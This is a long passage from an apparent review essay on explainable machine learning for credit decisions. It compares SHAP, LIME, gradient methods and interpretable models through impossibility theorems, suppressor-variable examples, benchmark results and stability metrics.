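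Lending provides a more direct comparison. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, released the HELOC data for a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin built a readable model instead. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes it as a two-layer additive model and notes that most algorithms perform about equally well on data like these, where every feature has a clear meaning. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the black boxes. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an even simpler model, with two rules of three conditions each, that was right in 72% of cases, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. That gap matters to a lender because it means about 200 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 applicants.

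Rudin explains such results by arguing that a dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which together form a "Rashomon set". If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. Finding that model can take a lot of computation and expert time, which Rudin considers justified when the decisions are serious.

These comparisons date from 2018 to 2021, so they don't show how readable models compare with the best models for tabular data in 2026. One of Rudin's policy proposals would produce that evidence by requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

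The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, because not every explanation is meant to replace the model. A feature attribution can correctly describe one person's score without predicting anyone else's. For the credit applicant, the contributions of 0.2, 1.2 and 1.0 are exact. SHAP came close to exact in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests on real data. On their additive models of COMPAS and HELOC, its average cosine distance from the true terms was between 0.000 and 0.003, where 0 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. LIME's distances on the same models ranged from 0.062 to 0.949, so SHAP's result does not extend to post hoc explanations in general.

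But people could already read those models. A lender's neural network cannot be checked in the same way, so nobody can find out which applicants got a wrong explanation. This practical part of Rudin's argument still holds, and Carmichael and Scheirer themselves favour readable models for high-stakes decisions.

### What contributions cannot reveal

Even an accurate attribution may not answer the reader's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for explainers that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the reference score. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

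A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose an applicant uses 60% of their available credit and the reference applicant uses 20%. The table gives the default risk that three possible models predict at different levels of utilisation.

| Model | Risk at 20% (reference) | Risk at 50% | Risk at 60% (applicant) | Risk at 70% | Attribution to utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
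| A | 10% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 20 points |
| B | 10% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20 points |
| C | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20 points |

Completeness requires the same attribution in all three cases, because utilisation is the only feature and the risk is 20 points above the reference. Yet cutting utilisation to 50% would lower the applicant's risk under model A, raise it under B and leave it unchanged under C. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which effect the cut would have.

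The theorem says that this can occur with any applicant and any pair of local behaviours. Suppose a reader has to decide from the attributions alone between two claims about the model near this applicant, such as "risk rises with utilisation" and "risk falls with utilisation". Specificity is the probability that the reader accepts the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the reader rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the claim. Then

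$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A reader who ignores the attributions and flips a fair coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof requires that the reference data include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the question is about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but logistic regressions don't. The proof works by adjusting the model far from the applicant until the attribution takes the desired value, as in the table, where the models differ in how they get from 10% to 30%.

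The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always correctly indicates whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change in the feature is small enough. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no feature-attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

A defender of SHAP can fairly answer that contributions were never meant to predict the effect of a small change. All three attributions in the table are correct, since utilisation does account for the 20 points. The defender can also fairly point out that the theorem is about the worst case, and training may seldom produce models like B. But Bilodeau and colleagues have evidence that the problem also occurs in trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on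 credit approval, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. They checked whether attributions showed which direction of change would raise the output, and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably.

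People do read contributions in the way the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

Their own remedy is to put the question to the model directly. To find out whether a feature affects the score near an applicant, one draws n random values from the range of interest, runs the model on each and checks whether the output changes. If the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, this test never reports an effect that isn't there. It detects an effect of size ε within a range of δ with probability

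$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, the formula gives 92% after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. A lender can do that many runs for an audit, but the method tests only one question at a time, and someone has to know which one to test.

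*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof, checked by the software Lean, of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument again uses the Rashomon set. If income and credit limit carry nearly the same information, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on credit limit. A ranking that stays the same for both models must then be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two features unranked.

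This affects readable models as well. Rudin uses the Rashomon set to argue that an accurate readable model probably exists, but the same set may contain several such models that would refuse an applicant for different reasons. Rudin accepts that a small change in the data can lead to a completely different model and sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. However, an applicant may be unhappy that the reason for a refusal depended on that choice.

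### A feature that predicts nothing

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the trouble starts before anyone tests an explainer, because most explainers have no stated problem to solve. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it should highlight. Features count as important because LIME highlights them, so there is no separate standard for judging whether it succeeded.

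Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, which helps a model only by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a small example. The target z is 1 or −1, the first feature is z + n, and the second feature is n, which is noise unrelated to z. In lending, z might be whether a borrower will default. The first feature could be the December card balance, which reflects both money trouble and Christmas shopping, and the second could be Christmas shopping alone. The best model subtracts one from the other:

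$$(z + n) - n = z$$

This model is always right, although a model that used only the second feature would do no better than chance.

For a borrower with z = 1 and n = 2, the card balance is 3 and Christmas shopping is 2. With the average of 0 as the reference, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the card balance a contribution of 3 and Christmas shopping a contribution of −2. The plain gradient gives 1 and −1, and LIME without bins gives about the same. Christmas shopping is unrelated to default, yet its attribution is two thirds as large as the card balance's under SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and about equally large under the other two methods. Looking only at the top features doesn't solve the problem, because Wilming and colleagues describe cases in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature.

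Perturbation tests don't detect this problem. Removing the suppressor makes the model's predictions worse, so an explanation that names it looks faithful. Adding the same amount of noise to either feature also changes this model's output by the same amount. A few methods give the suppressor an importance of zero because they use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. One reports the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which here is 1 for the card balance and 0 for Christmas shopping.

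Based on this example, Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement that an explainer should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people assume this association whenever they use an explanation to check a model or look for something to change. A recruiter who sees a large attribution for sex will probably conclude that the model favours one sex, but the model may be using sex to remove its influence from another feature.

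Readable models have the same weakness. The formula shows the suppressor's weight of −1, but a reader who doesn't know how the data were generated will still misinterpret it. Haufe and colleagues use this to argue against the idea that simple models are self-explanatory.

The obvious reply is that the attribution describes the model correctly, since the model does subtract the second feature. Whether an explanation should be true to the model or to the data is an old dispute, and the example shows why it matters. If the lender corrects the borrower's recorded Christmas shopping from 2 to 3 and leaves the balance alone, the output falls from 1 to 0, so a borrower with a mistake in that field needs to know that the field affects the output. But if the borrower really spends one unit more at Christmas, the card balance also rises by one and the output stays at 1, so the attribution would be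 useless as advice on what to do differently.

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what a particular group of users needs to know, state that need as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it against known answers. A regulator checking whether a model uses sex unfairly and a developer looking for features the model doesn't use need different methods, and Haufe and colleagues argue that no current method serves both.

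*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that how often suppressors distort real explanations is difficult to estimate and may differ a lot between applications. Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the target, and they say the correct attribution is unclear once there is a slight relation. The example proves that the misreading is possible, but a lender would have to study its own data to find out whether it matters.

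### When the lender chooses the explanation

The arguments so far assume that whoever produces the explanation wants it to be informative, but Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is often false in the cases where explanations matter most. A lender that has refused an applicant wants the refusal to stand, while the applicant wants it overturned. If the lender can choose among many explanations, it can pick one that supports the refusal, so the explanation no longer protects the applicant.

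The credit applicant's figures show how easy this is. Suppose some of the recorded inquiries are errors, and the lender has to give two reasons. If the reference is the average applicant, the two largest contributions are inquiries (1.2) and history (1.0), so the applicant will see the mistake and can dispute it. If the reference is the approved applicant, the two largest are utilisation (1.7) and history (1.0), and inquiries don't appear. Both lists would pass a benchmark, because the contributions in each are correct.

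The lender can also choose the explainer and its settings, among other things. Carmichael and Scheirer complain that practitioners can adjust these until the explanations "look right". Haufe and colleagues point out that a provider who must justify a decision can exploit disagreement between methods to give almost any explanation, and that developers can choose the faithfulness metric that makes their own explainer look good. A benchmark can limit this freedom only if someone other than the lender chooses the metric.

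Shanklin and colleagues accept that ambiguity can let providers select explanations that are hard to contest, but they argue that the setting can narrow the choice. In their study of notices to refused applicants, they find that the setting justifies some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure and leaves others open. Their argument works best if a regulator fixes the reference and the method before anyone applies. If the lender makes the open choices after seeing the file, the objection still holds.

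Switching to a readable model does not by itself remove the conflict of interest. The lender in the example uses a logistic regression with three features, which is about as readable as a model can be, and could still choose a convenient reference. The applicant would be better protected if the lender published the formula, because anyone could then recompute the score without the erroneous inquiries.

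### Checking outputs instead of explaining them

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, side with most of these critics and draw a more radical conclusion. Their position paper has dozens of authors, including Haufe. They repeat the argument about suppressors and hold that post hoc methods explain "the model, not the world". They also touch on the conflict of interest, citing large companies that ran hiring algorithms without human oversight because explanations suggested the algorithms were fair. This led to significant discrimination.

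They adopt Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary, and extend it into what they call a paradox. If the explanation is imperfect, its relation to the model is unclear, so another model has to explain that relation, and so on without end. This regress is not convincing, because one can measure how far an explanation departs from a model without explaining the departure, and an incomplete explanation may still be enough for the question at hand. For example, an applicant who wants to know whether the inquiries mattered doesn't need a full description of the network.

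Their empirical argument is stronger. They cite an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased model, shown with explanations, lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias. This is consistent with the experiments with fraud analysts, in which explanations made the analysts more confident but not significantly more accurate.

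Afroogh and colleagues propose verification in place of explanations for users. Qualified experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it if it performed well. Afroogh and colleagues compare this to the use of acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. Researchers could still study how models work internally, and developers could still use attribution methods to find bugs.

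Certification would show a lender whether a model works well overall. It would be less useful to an applicant refused because of a typing error, since a model can pass every test of overall performance and still be wrong about that person. The applicant would need to know which entries in the file led to the refusal, and US law would still require the lender to give its principal reasons.

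## Why benchmarks disagree about which method is best

Two benchmarks rank LIME and SHAP in opposite orders on HELOC, the credit-report data on homeowners. In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues scored explainers against the coefficients of a logistic regression. Carmichael and Scheirer scored them against the separate terms of two additive models, one built from smooth curves and the other from small neural networks. The table gives OpenXAI's rank agreement, which is the share of top features in the right position, and Carmichael and Scheirer's cosine distance, which is 0 when an explanation points in the same direction as the model's terms.

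| Explainer on HELOC | Rank agreement with coefficients (higher is better) | Distance from the terms, curves (lower is better) | Distance from the terms, neural networks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | | |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.949 | 0.193 |
| SHAP | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.029 | | |
| Random control | 0.046 | | |

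SHAP did worse than a random list in the first benchmark but made almost no error in the second. A lender's choice between LIME and SHAP would depend on which paper it had read.

### Two right answers for the same data

The coefficients are slopes, which LIME estimates when run as Agarwal and colleagues ran it, and the additive terms are contributions, which SHAP estimates. The reversal therefore has the same explanation as the credit example, in which two correct lists scored badly against each other.

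OpenXAI's other results support this explanation. Gradient x Input and SHAP compute their numbers in very different ways, but both return contributions, and on HELOC both have a rank agreement of 0.029 and a rank correlation of 0.291.

OpenXAI turns off the final step of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by the difference between the input and a reference input. If that step were on, with Captum's default reference of zero, Integrated Gradients would rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as Gradient x Input does. Its rank agreement would fall from 1.000 to 0.029 for the same model and applicants.

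The size of the gap depends on the data. The next table gives the rank correlation with the coefficients for all of OpenXAI's logistic regressions outside health. The three gradient methods that return slopes score 1.000 on every dataset, and the random control scores about 0. Give Me Some Credit contains the financial details of 102,209 people and whether each got into financial distress within two years.

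| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Gradient x Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.973 | 0.868 | 0.895 |
| Adult | 0.876 | 0.319 | 0.215 |
| HELOC | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| COMPAS | 0.981 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| German Credit | 0.995 | −0.001 | 0.122 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.920 | −0.053 | −0.006 |

On the synthetic data, slopes and contributions look almost interchangeable, probably because each scaled feature has a similar value in most cases, so multiplying the slopes by these values seldom changes their order. On Give Me Some Credit, the order of SHAP's contributions is unrelated to the order of the slopes.

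Both winning scores on HELOC follow almost directly from the definitions, so neither is strong evidence of quality. A near-perfect score mainly confirms that the software computes correctly. The derivative of a logistic regression is its coefficients, all multiplied by the same positive number, so the plain gradient must rank the features correctly. When a model adds up separate one-feature terms, a feature's exact SHAP value is its term minus that term's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before scoring, which recovers the original term.

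LIME's results are more informative because LIME estimates slopes from random samples. With 1,000 samples close to each applicant, it found 91% of the steepest slopes in OpenXAI's HELOC test but put only 68% in the right position. Most of its errors therefore came from putting the right features in the wrong order.

LIME's distance of 0.949 in the other benchmark is harder to interpret. Carmichael and Scheirer used 5,000 samples and otherwise kept the package's default settings, which spread the samples across the whole dataset instead of concentrating them near the applicant. Their scoring may also have helped SHAP. An additive model's terms can be shifted without changing its predictions, for example by adding 5 to each of three terms and subtracting 15 from the intercept. In the credit model, that shift would change the applicant's terms from 0.2, 1.2 and 1.0 to 5.2, 6.2 and 6.0. Adding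 back the averages would then turn a SHAP explanation of all zeros into 5, 5 and 5, which is 0.003 from the right answer. A LIME explanation with every slope right would give 0.2, 1.2 and 1.0, a distance of 0.087.

The effect on the HELOC results depends on how large the averages were compared with the differences between applicants. SHAP's lead is probably real, since theory predicts it, but the size of LIME's error may be partly due to the scoring.

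Even when the known answer is the same, the ranking of methods can depend on how one measures an explanation's closeness to it. On Carmichael and Scheirer's random formulas, the explainers LIME and MAPLE swapped places when the measure changed from cosine distance, which compares only direction, to Euclidean distance, which also reflects size.

### Whether the metrics agree with each other

Metrics that don't require a known answer also disagree. Researchers noticed this first with images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al., 2020) used reliability tests from psychology and found that popular metrics ranked explainers inconsistently from one image to the next. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr et al., 2023) examined metrics for tabular classification and found that they didn't agree on which explanations were the most faithful.

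Hedström, Bommer and colleagues responded in 2023 with MetaQuantus, a method for testing the metrics themselves by disturbing the input or the model. After a disturbance too small to matter, a good metric should give nearly the same scores and rank the explainers in the same order. After a severe disturbance, the scores should change clearly. A metric that fails either test is too noisy or too insensitive to use.

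Passing both tests shows that a metric is reliable, but not that it measures what the user wants to know. On the credit model, for example, infidelity ranks the slopes above the contributions, and faithfulness correlation does the reverse. Small changes to the applicant's values alter neither ranking, so testing resistance to such changes gives no reason to choose one metric over the other.

Two metrics can conflict sharply, as results on the Adult dataset show. *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods* (Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, 2022) measures fidelity, which is how well a simple model built from the explanation reproduces the original model's decisions. It also measures what it calls faithfulness, by checking whether removing the features with the largest attributions lowers the model's performance most. The table adds OpenXAI's PGI, which was computed for a different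 logistic regression on the same data.

| Metric, logistic regression on Adult (higher is better) | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness by removal | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| PGI | 0.126 | 0.062 |

The last two rows fit the pattern that small noise favours slopes and removal favours contributions. LIME's high fidelity has a simpler cause. Naretto and colleagues measured fidelity on the same cases that LIME had used to fit its simple model. SHAP produces no such model, so they built one from its attributions. In their benchmark, LIME beat SHAP on fidelity for all nine combinations of model and dataset, and SHAP beat LIME on faithfulness for eight of them.

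Carmichael and Scheirer also have evidence that an explainer can reproduce a model's output without getting the contributions right. They ranked four explainers by how accurately their attributions added up to the output, and again by how close the attributions came to the true contributions. On HELOC, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.8 for the additive neural network but only 0.2 for the model built from curves. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only four explainers.

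The broadest recent comparison on tabular data is by Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They took 32 classification datasets from a curated collection and trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each. They picked up to five cases per class that all three models classified correctly, and up to five per class that all three got wrong. They then explained every prediction for these cases with LIME, SHAP and feature ablation.

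Two of the five metrics in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark concern faithfulness. The faithfulness estimate replaces features with a neutral value and correlates the changes in the model's output with the attributions, so 1 is the best possible score. Selectivity replaces the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and a low value means that the output fell quickly. Pereira and colleagues reversed the sign of the faithfulness estimate in their results so that lower would always be better. The table below restores the original sign and shows the range of average scores, with models grouped by accuracy and correct and wrong cases separated.

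| Explainer | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 |
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.63 |

Feature ablation wins easily on the first metric, but it has a built-in advantage because the metric checks attributions the same way ablation computes them. If both use the same replacement values, the correlation is 1 for any model. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and recommend selectivity as a fairer way to compare ablation with the other two methods.

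However, selectivity barely separates the explainers. Within any one group of models, the best and worst differ by at most 0.041. The explainers may have produced similar rankings, or the metric may be insensitive to the ranking. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, which would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

LIME and SHAP may have scored low on the first metric because of their settings. Both used 200 samples per explanation, but the datasets had an average of 93 features and one had 1,776. SHAP's software solves for one unknown per feature, so 200 samples can't determine 1,776 attributions. LIME used a neighbourhood so narrow that almost all the samples can get a weight close to zero, which Pereira and colleagues suggest made its results erratic. LIME also estimates slopes, whereas the metric measures the effect of replacing a value. The study therefore shows how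 these explainers perform with a small fixed budget, which many users will have, but it is weak evidence that ablation describes models better.

Similar conflicts occur with explanations written by language models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two faithfulness tests to such explanations. On a set of commonsense questions, the tests gave opposite verdicts in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. The average across the four models was 48%, close to the 50% expected if both tests gave their verdicts by coin flip.

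### Whether a ranking holds for other models and data

The ranking of methods can change with the dataset even when the benchmark, the metric and the type of model stay the same, as it does for OpenXAI's neural networks. On HELOC, the four slope methods have a PGI of 0.079 to 0.082, while SHAP and Gradient x Input score 0.044 and 0.046, barely above the random control's 0.042. On German Credit, Gradient x Input (0.065) and SHAP (0.063) score higher than the slope methods (0.053 to 0.057), and the control scores 0.030.

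One reason may be that German Credit has many categories, which expand its 20 features into 60 columns, most of them yes-or-no. Adding noise to such a column can only flip its value, and a neural network's slope at an applicant's current values may poorly predict the effect of a flip. The lead is also small compared with the sampling error, since the test set has only 200 people. Either way, Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are the most faithful describes an average over datasets, and a lender with mostly categorical data has little reason to rely on it.

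Carmichael and Scheirer's results vary even between two models of the same data. On Boston house prices, LIME came last of five explainers on the model built from curves, with a distance of 0.709, but second on the additive neural network, with 0.182. SHAP came first on both, so the top method can stay the same while the order below it changes.

Pereira and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations, and they suspect that the complexity of the dataset matters more. But the number of samples was fixed, so LIME and SHAP also had the least information per feature on the datasets with the most features.

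### When explainers disagree about one prediction

Without a ranking to rely on, a lender might run several explainers and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

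In the interviews, 84% of the participants also said they count different top features as a conflict, 76% opposite signs, 72% a different order among the top features, and 64% a different order for particular features of interest. Hardly anyone compared the values themselves, and all but one said that values from different explainers aren't comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values.

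That observation is correct, but it also applies to order and sign. One participant described one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against denial, and called this "a clear disagreement". Yet two explanations can give opposite signs and both be right, as when the credit applicant's length of history has a slope of −0.5 and a contribution of +1.0. Participants treated some differences as harmless and others as errors, although both kinds can arise because the explainers measure different things.

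Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on four real datasets, with models ranging from logistic regressions to image networks, and found frequent disagreement across all types of model and data. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite explainer, or didn't know what to do.

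Disagreement may be especially common in fairness-critical decisions. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared four ways of ranking the columns of a database by importance. Most of the methods agreed when the model predicted a quantity, but they agreed much less when it sorted cases into classes, as a loan-approval model does. They studied importance across all predictions, so their finding may not hold for individual ones. They also found that removing one column at a time often gave results similar to Shapley values with much less computation.

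*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explainers agree about them. This might remove some conflicts caused by the model's complexity, but it can't remove the conflict between slopes and contributions, which occurs even in the three-feature credit model. Explainers can also agree and all be wrong, as Katakam points out.

### Tests on many equally accurate models

A lender usually picks one model from several that predict about equally well, so it also matters whether an explainer works on all of them. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models each on California house prices and wine quality. They kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine, all based on decision trees. They then applied five checks that don't require a known correct answer.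 One is that shifting the feature an explanation ranks first should change the prediction more than shifting the feature it ranks last by the same amount. The table shows how often each check failed.

| What went wrong | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature had less effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models had the same top feature but reacted to it in opposite directions | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
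| Two models had different top features, but their sensitivities didn't differ to match | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| A feature with almost no attribution still had an effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two attributions were out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

LIME fails slightly less often than SHAP on most of the checks. This is expected because shifting every feature by the same amount measures something close to a slope. Spieker and colleagues say that a failed check doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is wrong.

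The third row matters most for choosing among models. When two equally accurate models had different top features according to SHAP, their behaviour differed accordingly only about as often as it would with random attributions. Spieker and colleagues suggest that such differences often come from the explainer rather than the models. But the top features differed in only 10% to 12% of comparisons, and models can differ in feature contributions without differing in sensitivity. A lender should be wary of choosing one model over another because its SHAP explanations look more acceptable, though two datasets about houses and wine can't show how often this would mislead.

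LIME almost never named different top features for different models. On the wine dataset, it named the same feature for all 27 models in nearly every test case. That feature may really dominate the models' predictions, or LIME may miss differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open.

The dataset affected the scores much more than the explainer did. The average rank correlation between attributions and the effects of the shifts was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on housing, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine. With SHAP, every housing model scored well above every wine model, with averages of 0.58 to 0.66 compared with 0.20 to 0.35. An explainer's score on someone else's data is therefore a poor predictor of its score on a lender's own data, even if the explainers rank in the same order on both.

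### What a table must state for its ranking to be usable

Shanklin and colleagues argue that only a definite claim can be checked for accuracy. If so, a table of scores should begin by stating the claim it tests. For OpenXAI's agreement scores, the claim would be that an explainer finds the features with the steepest slopes in a logistic regression. That ranking could help a developer check which inputs the model reacts to most, but not someone who wants to know why an applicant's score is above average.

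Explainers with the same name can compute different things. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that define an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow from the reference to the input, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity a method passes back through a network. Two versions of SHAP in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests differ in the first choice. On the additive neural network for Boston house prices, ordinary SHAP had a distance of 0.001 from the true terms, while a version that fills in absent features from similar cases had a distance of 0.209. Carmichael and Scheirer found the weaker result surprising, but that version can credit a feature for information it shares with others, while the known answer credits a feature only for its own term.

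Anyone who ranks features by slope also has to state how the features were scaled. OpenXAI scales them from 0 to 1, so a coefficient is the effect of moving across a feature's whole range. One extremely rich applicant widens the range of income, which raises its coefficient relative to those of other features. Removing that applicant from the data could change the "correct" ranking for everyone else.

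The number of features that count as "top" also needs to be stated. According to the OpenXAI paper, the agreement scores cover every possible number, K. A random list of K of HELOC's 23 features should share K/23 of them with the right answer, which averages 0.52 over every K. The random control scored 0.149, close to the 0.152 expected if K ran only from 1 to 6, a quarter of the features. The control's scores on the other credit, income and bail datasets fit the same pattern, so the published agreement scores probably describe only the top quarter of each list. That may well be the part people read, but the scores would be much higher if they covered the rest.

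Readers also need the spread of the scores and the number of cases behind them. In Naretto and colleagues' benchmark, LIME beat SHAP for faithfulness on only one combination of model and dataset, logistic regression on German Credit, by 0.23 to 0.19. The standard deviations were about 0.6 over 50 applicants, so each average has a standard error of nearly 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 could easily be chance.

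A lender can use this information to judge whether a published ranking applies to its own question, but the results from other models and datasets suggest that it should still rerun the comparison. This need not take much work, because OpenXAI's code accepts new datasets, models and explainers. The lender would first have to decide whether it wants slopes or contributions, because running the code with the wrong known answer would reproduce the reversal seen on HELOC.

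## Whether similar applicants should get similar explanations

Suppose a lender refuses the same loan to two people with almost identical records. One letter gives recent inquiries as the main reason, and the other gives a short credit history. If the two applicants compare letters, they have grounds to distrust both, because nothing in their records seems to account for the difference. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, credit Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) with the first formal measure of this problem. The measure rests on the argument that "similar inputs should lead to similar explanations".

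An explainer can give similar applicants different explanations for two reasons that are easy to confuse. It may rely on random sampling and return a different list each time it runs, even for the same person, which is an error because neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Or it may respond to the small difference between the two applicants, which may be correct.

### Different reasons for the same person

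LIME scores randomly generated variants of the applicant, so its coefficients depend on which variants it generates. *S-LIME* (2021) describes a test in which LIME explained one prediction on breast cancer data 100 times, and only three features appeared consistently.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures of how much LIME's explanations vary between repeated runs and applied them to credit-risk data. As *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) summarises them, the Variables Stability Index shows whether the runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index shows whether those features get similar weights. The first index matters most to a lender that reports only the names of the top features.

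SHAP can also give the same applicant different explanations on different runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German Credit in which a neural network confidently classifies an applicant as a bad risk. In one run, SHAP's top three features are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run, on the same model and applicant, they are savings, checking account status and credit history. SHAP fills in "unknown" features from a background sample of other people, and the researchers drew a new sample of 100 people for each run.

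They repeated this on four datasets with several kinds of model and found substantial disagreement throughout, including on predictions the models made with high confidence. They also retrained the models with different random seeds. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on small datasets, and rerunning SHAP changed them more on large ones. Some of the variation between runs may come from SHAP's choice of feature subsets, which the researchers couldn't fully control.

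The choice of measure affects how serious the variation looks. Suppose one run gives the credit applicant contributions of 0.2, 1.2 and 1.0, and the next gives 0.2, 1.09 and 1.11. The distance between the two lists is only 10% of the first list's length, but the main reason has changed from inquiries to history. In Hwang and colleagues' results, too, distances often suggested stability while the top features changed.

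More sampling reduces the variation but takes time. One SHAP run on 9,000 people from the Give Me Some Credit dataset took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. A faster remedy is to replace the random background sample with a fixed summary of the training data, made by grouping similar people. This reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. Similarly, fixing the random seed makes the software repeat one draw but doesn't make that draw more accurate.

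### Measures of change between neighbours

To measure how an explanation responds to small differences, a benchmark makes slightly altered copies x′ of an applicant x and compares their explanations. The simplest scores are the average and the largest change:

$$\text{Average sensitivity} = \underset{x'}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert e_x - e_{x'}\rVert \qquad \text{Maximum sensitivity} = \max_{x'}\,\lVert e_x - e_{x'}\rVert$$

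Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides by how far the copy is from the original:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e_x - e_{x'}\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

OpenXAI's three stability metrics each divide the percentage change in the explanation by another percentage change. The denominator is the percentage change in the input for relative input stability (RIS), in the model's internal representation for relative representation stability (RRS), and in the predicted probability for relative output stability (ROS). Higher values mean less stability, despite the metrics' names.

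The credit model shows how these scores behave. Copying the applicant and raising inquiries from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the probability of default from 0.917 to 0.923. The table gives the scores of two correct explanations on this one copy, with the log-odds as the internal representation.

| Score (lower is more stable) | Contributions to the log-odds | Slopes of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the explanation | 0.080 | 0.0068 |
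| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.80 | 0.068 |
| RIS | 1.27 | 1.63 |
| RRS | 1.52 | 1.95 |
| ROS | 7.9 | 10.1 |

With only one copy, average and maximum sensitivity are the same. A second copy with inquiries of 1.45 would change the contributions by 0.04, making the average sensitivity 0.06 and the maximum 0.08.

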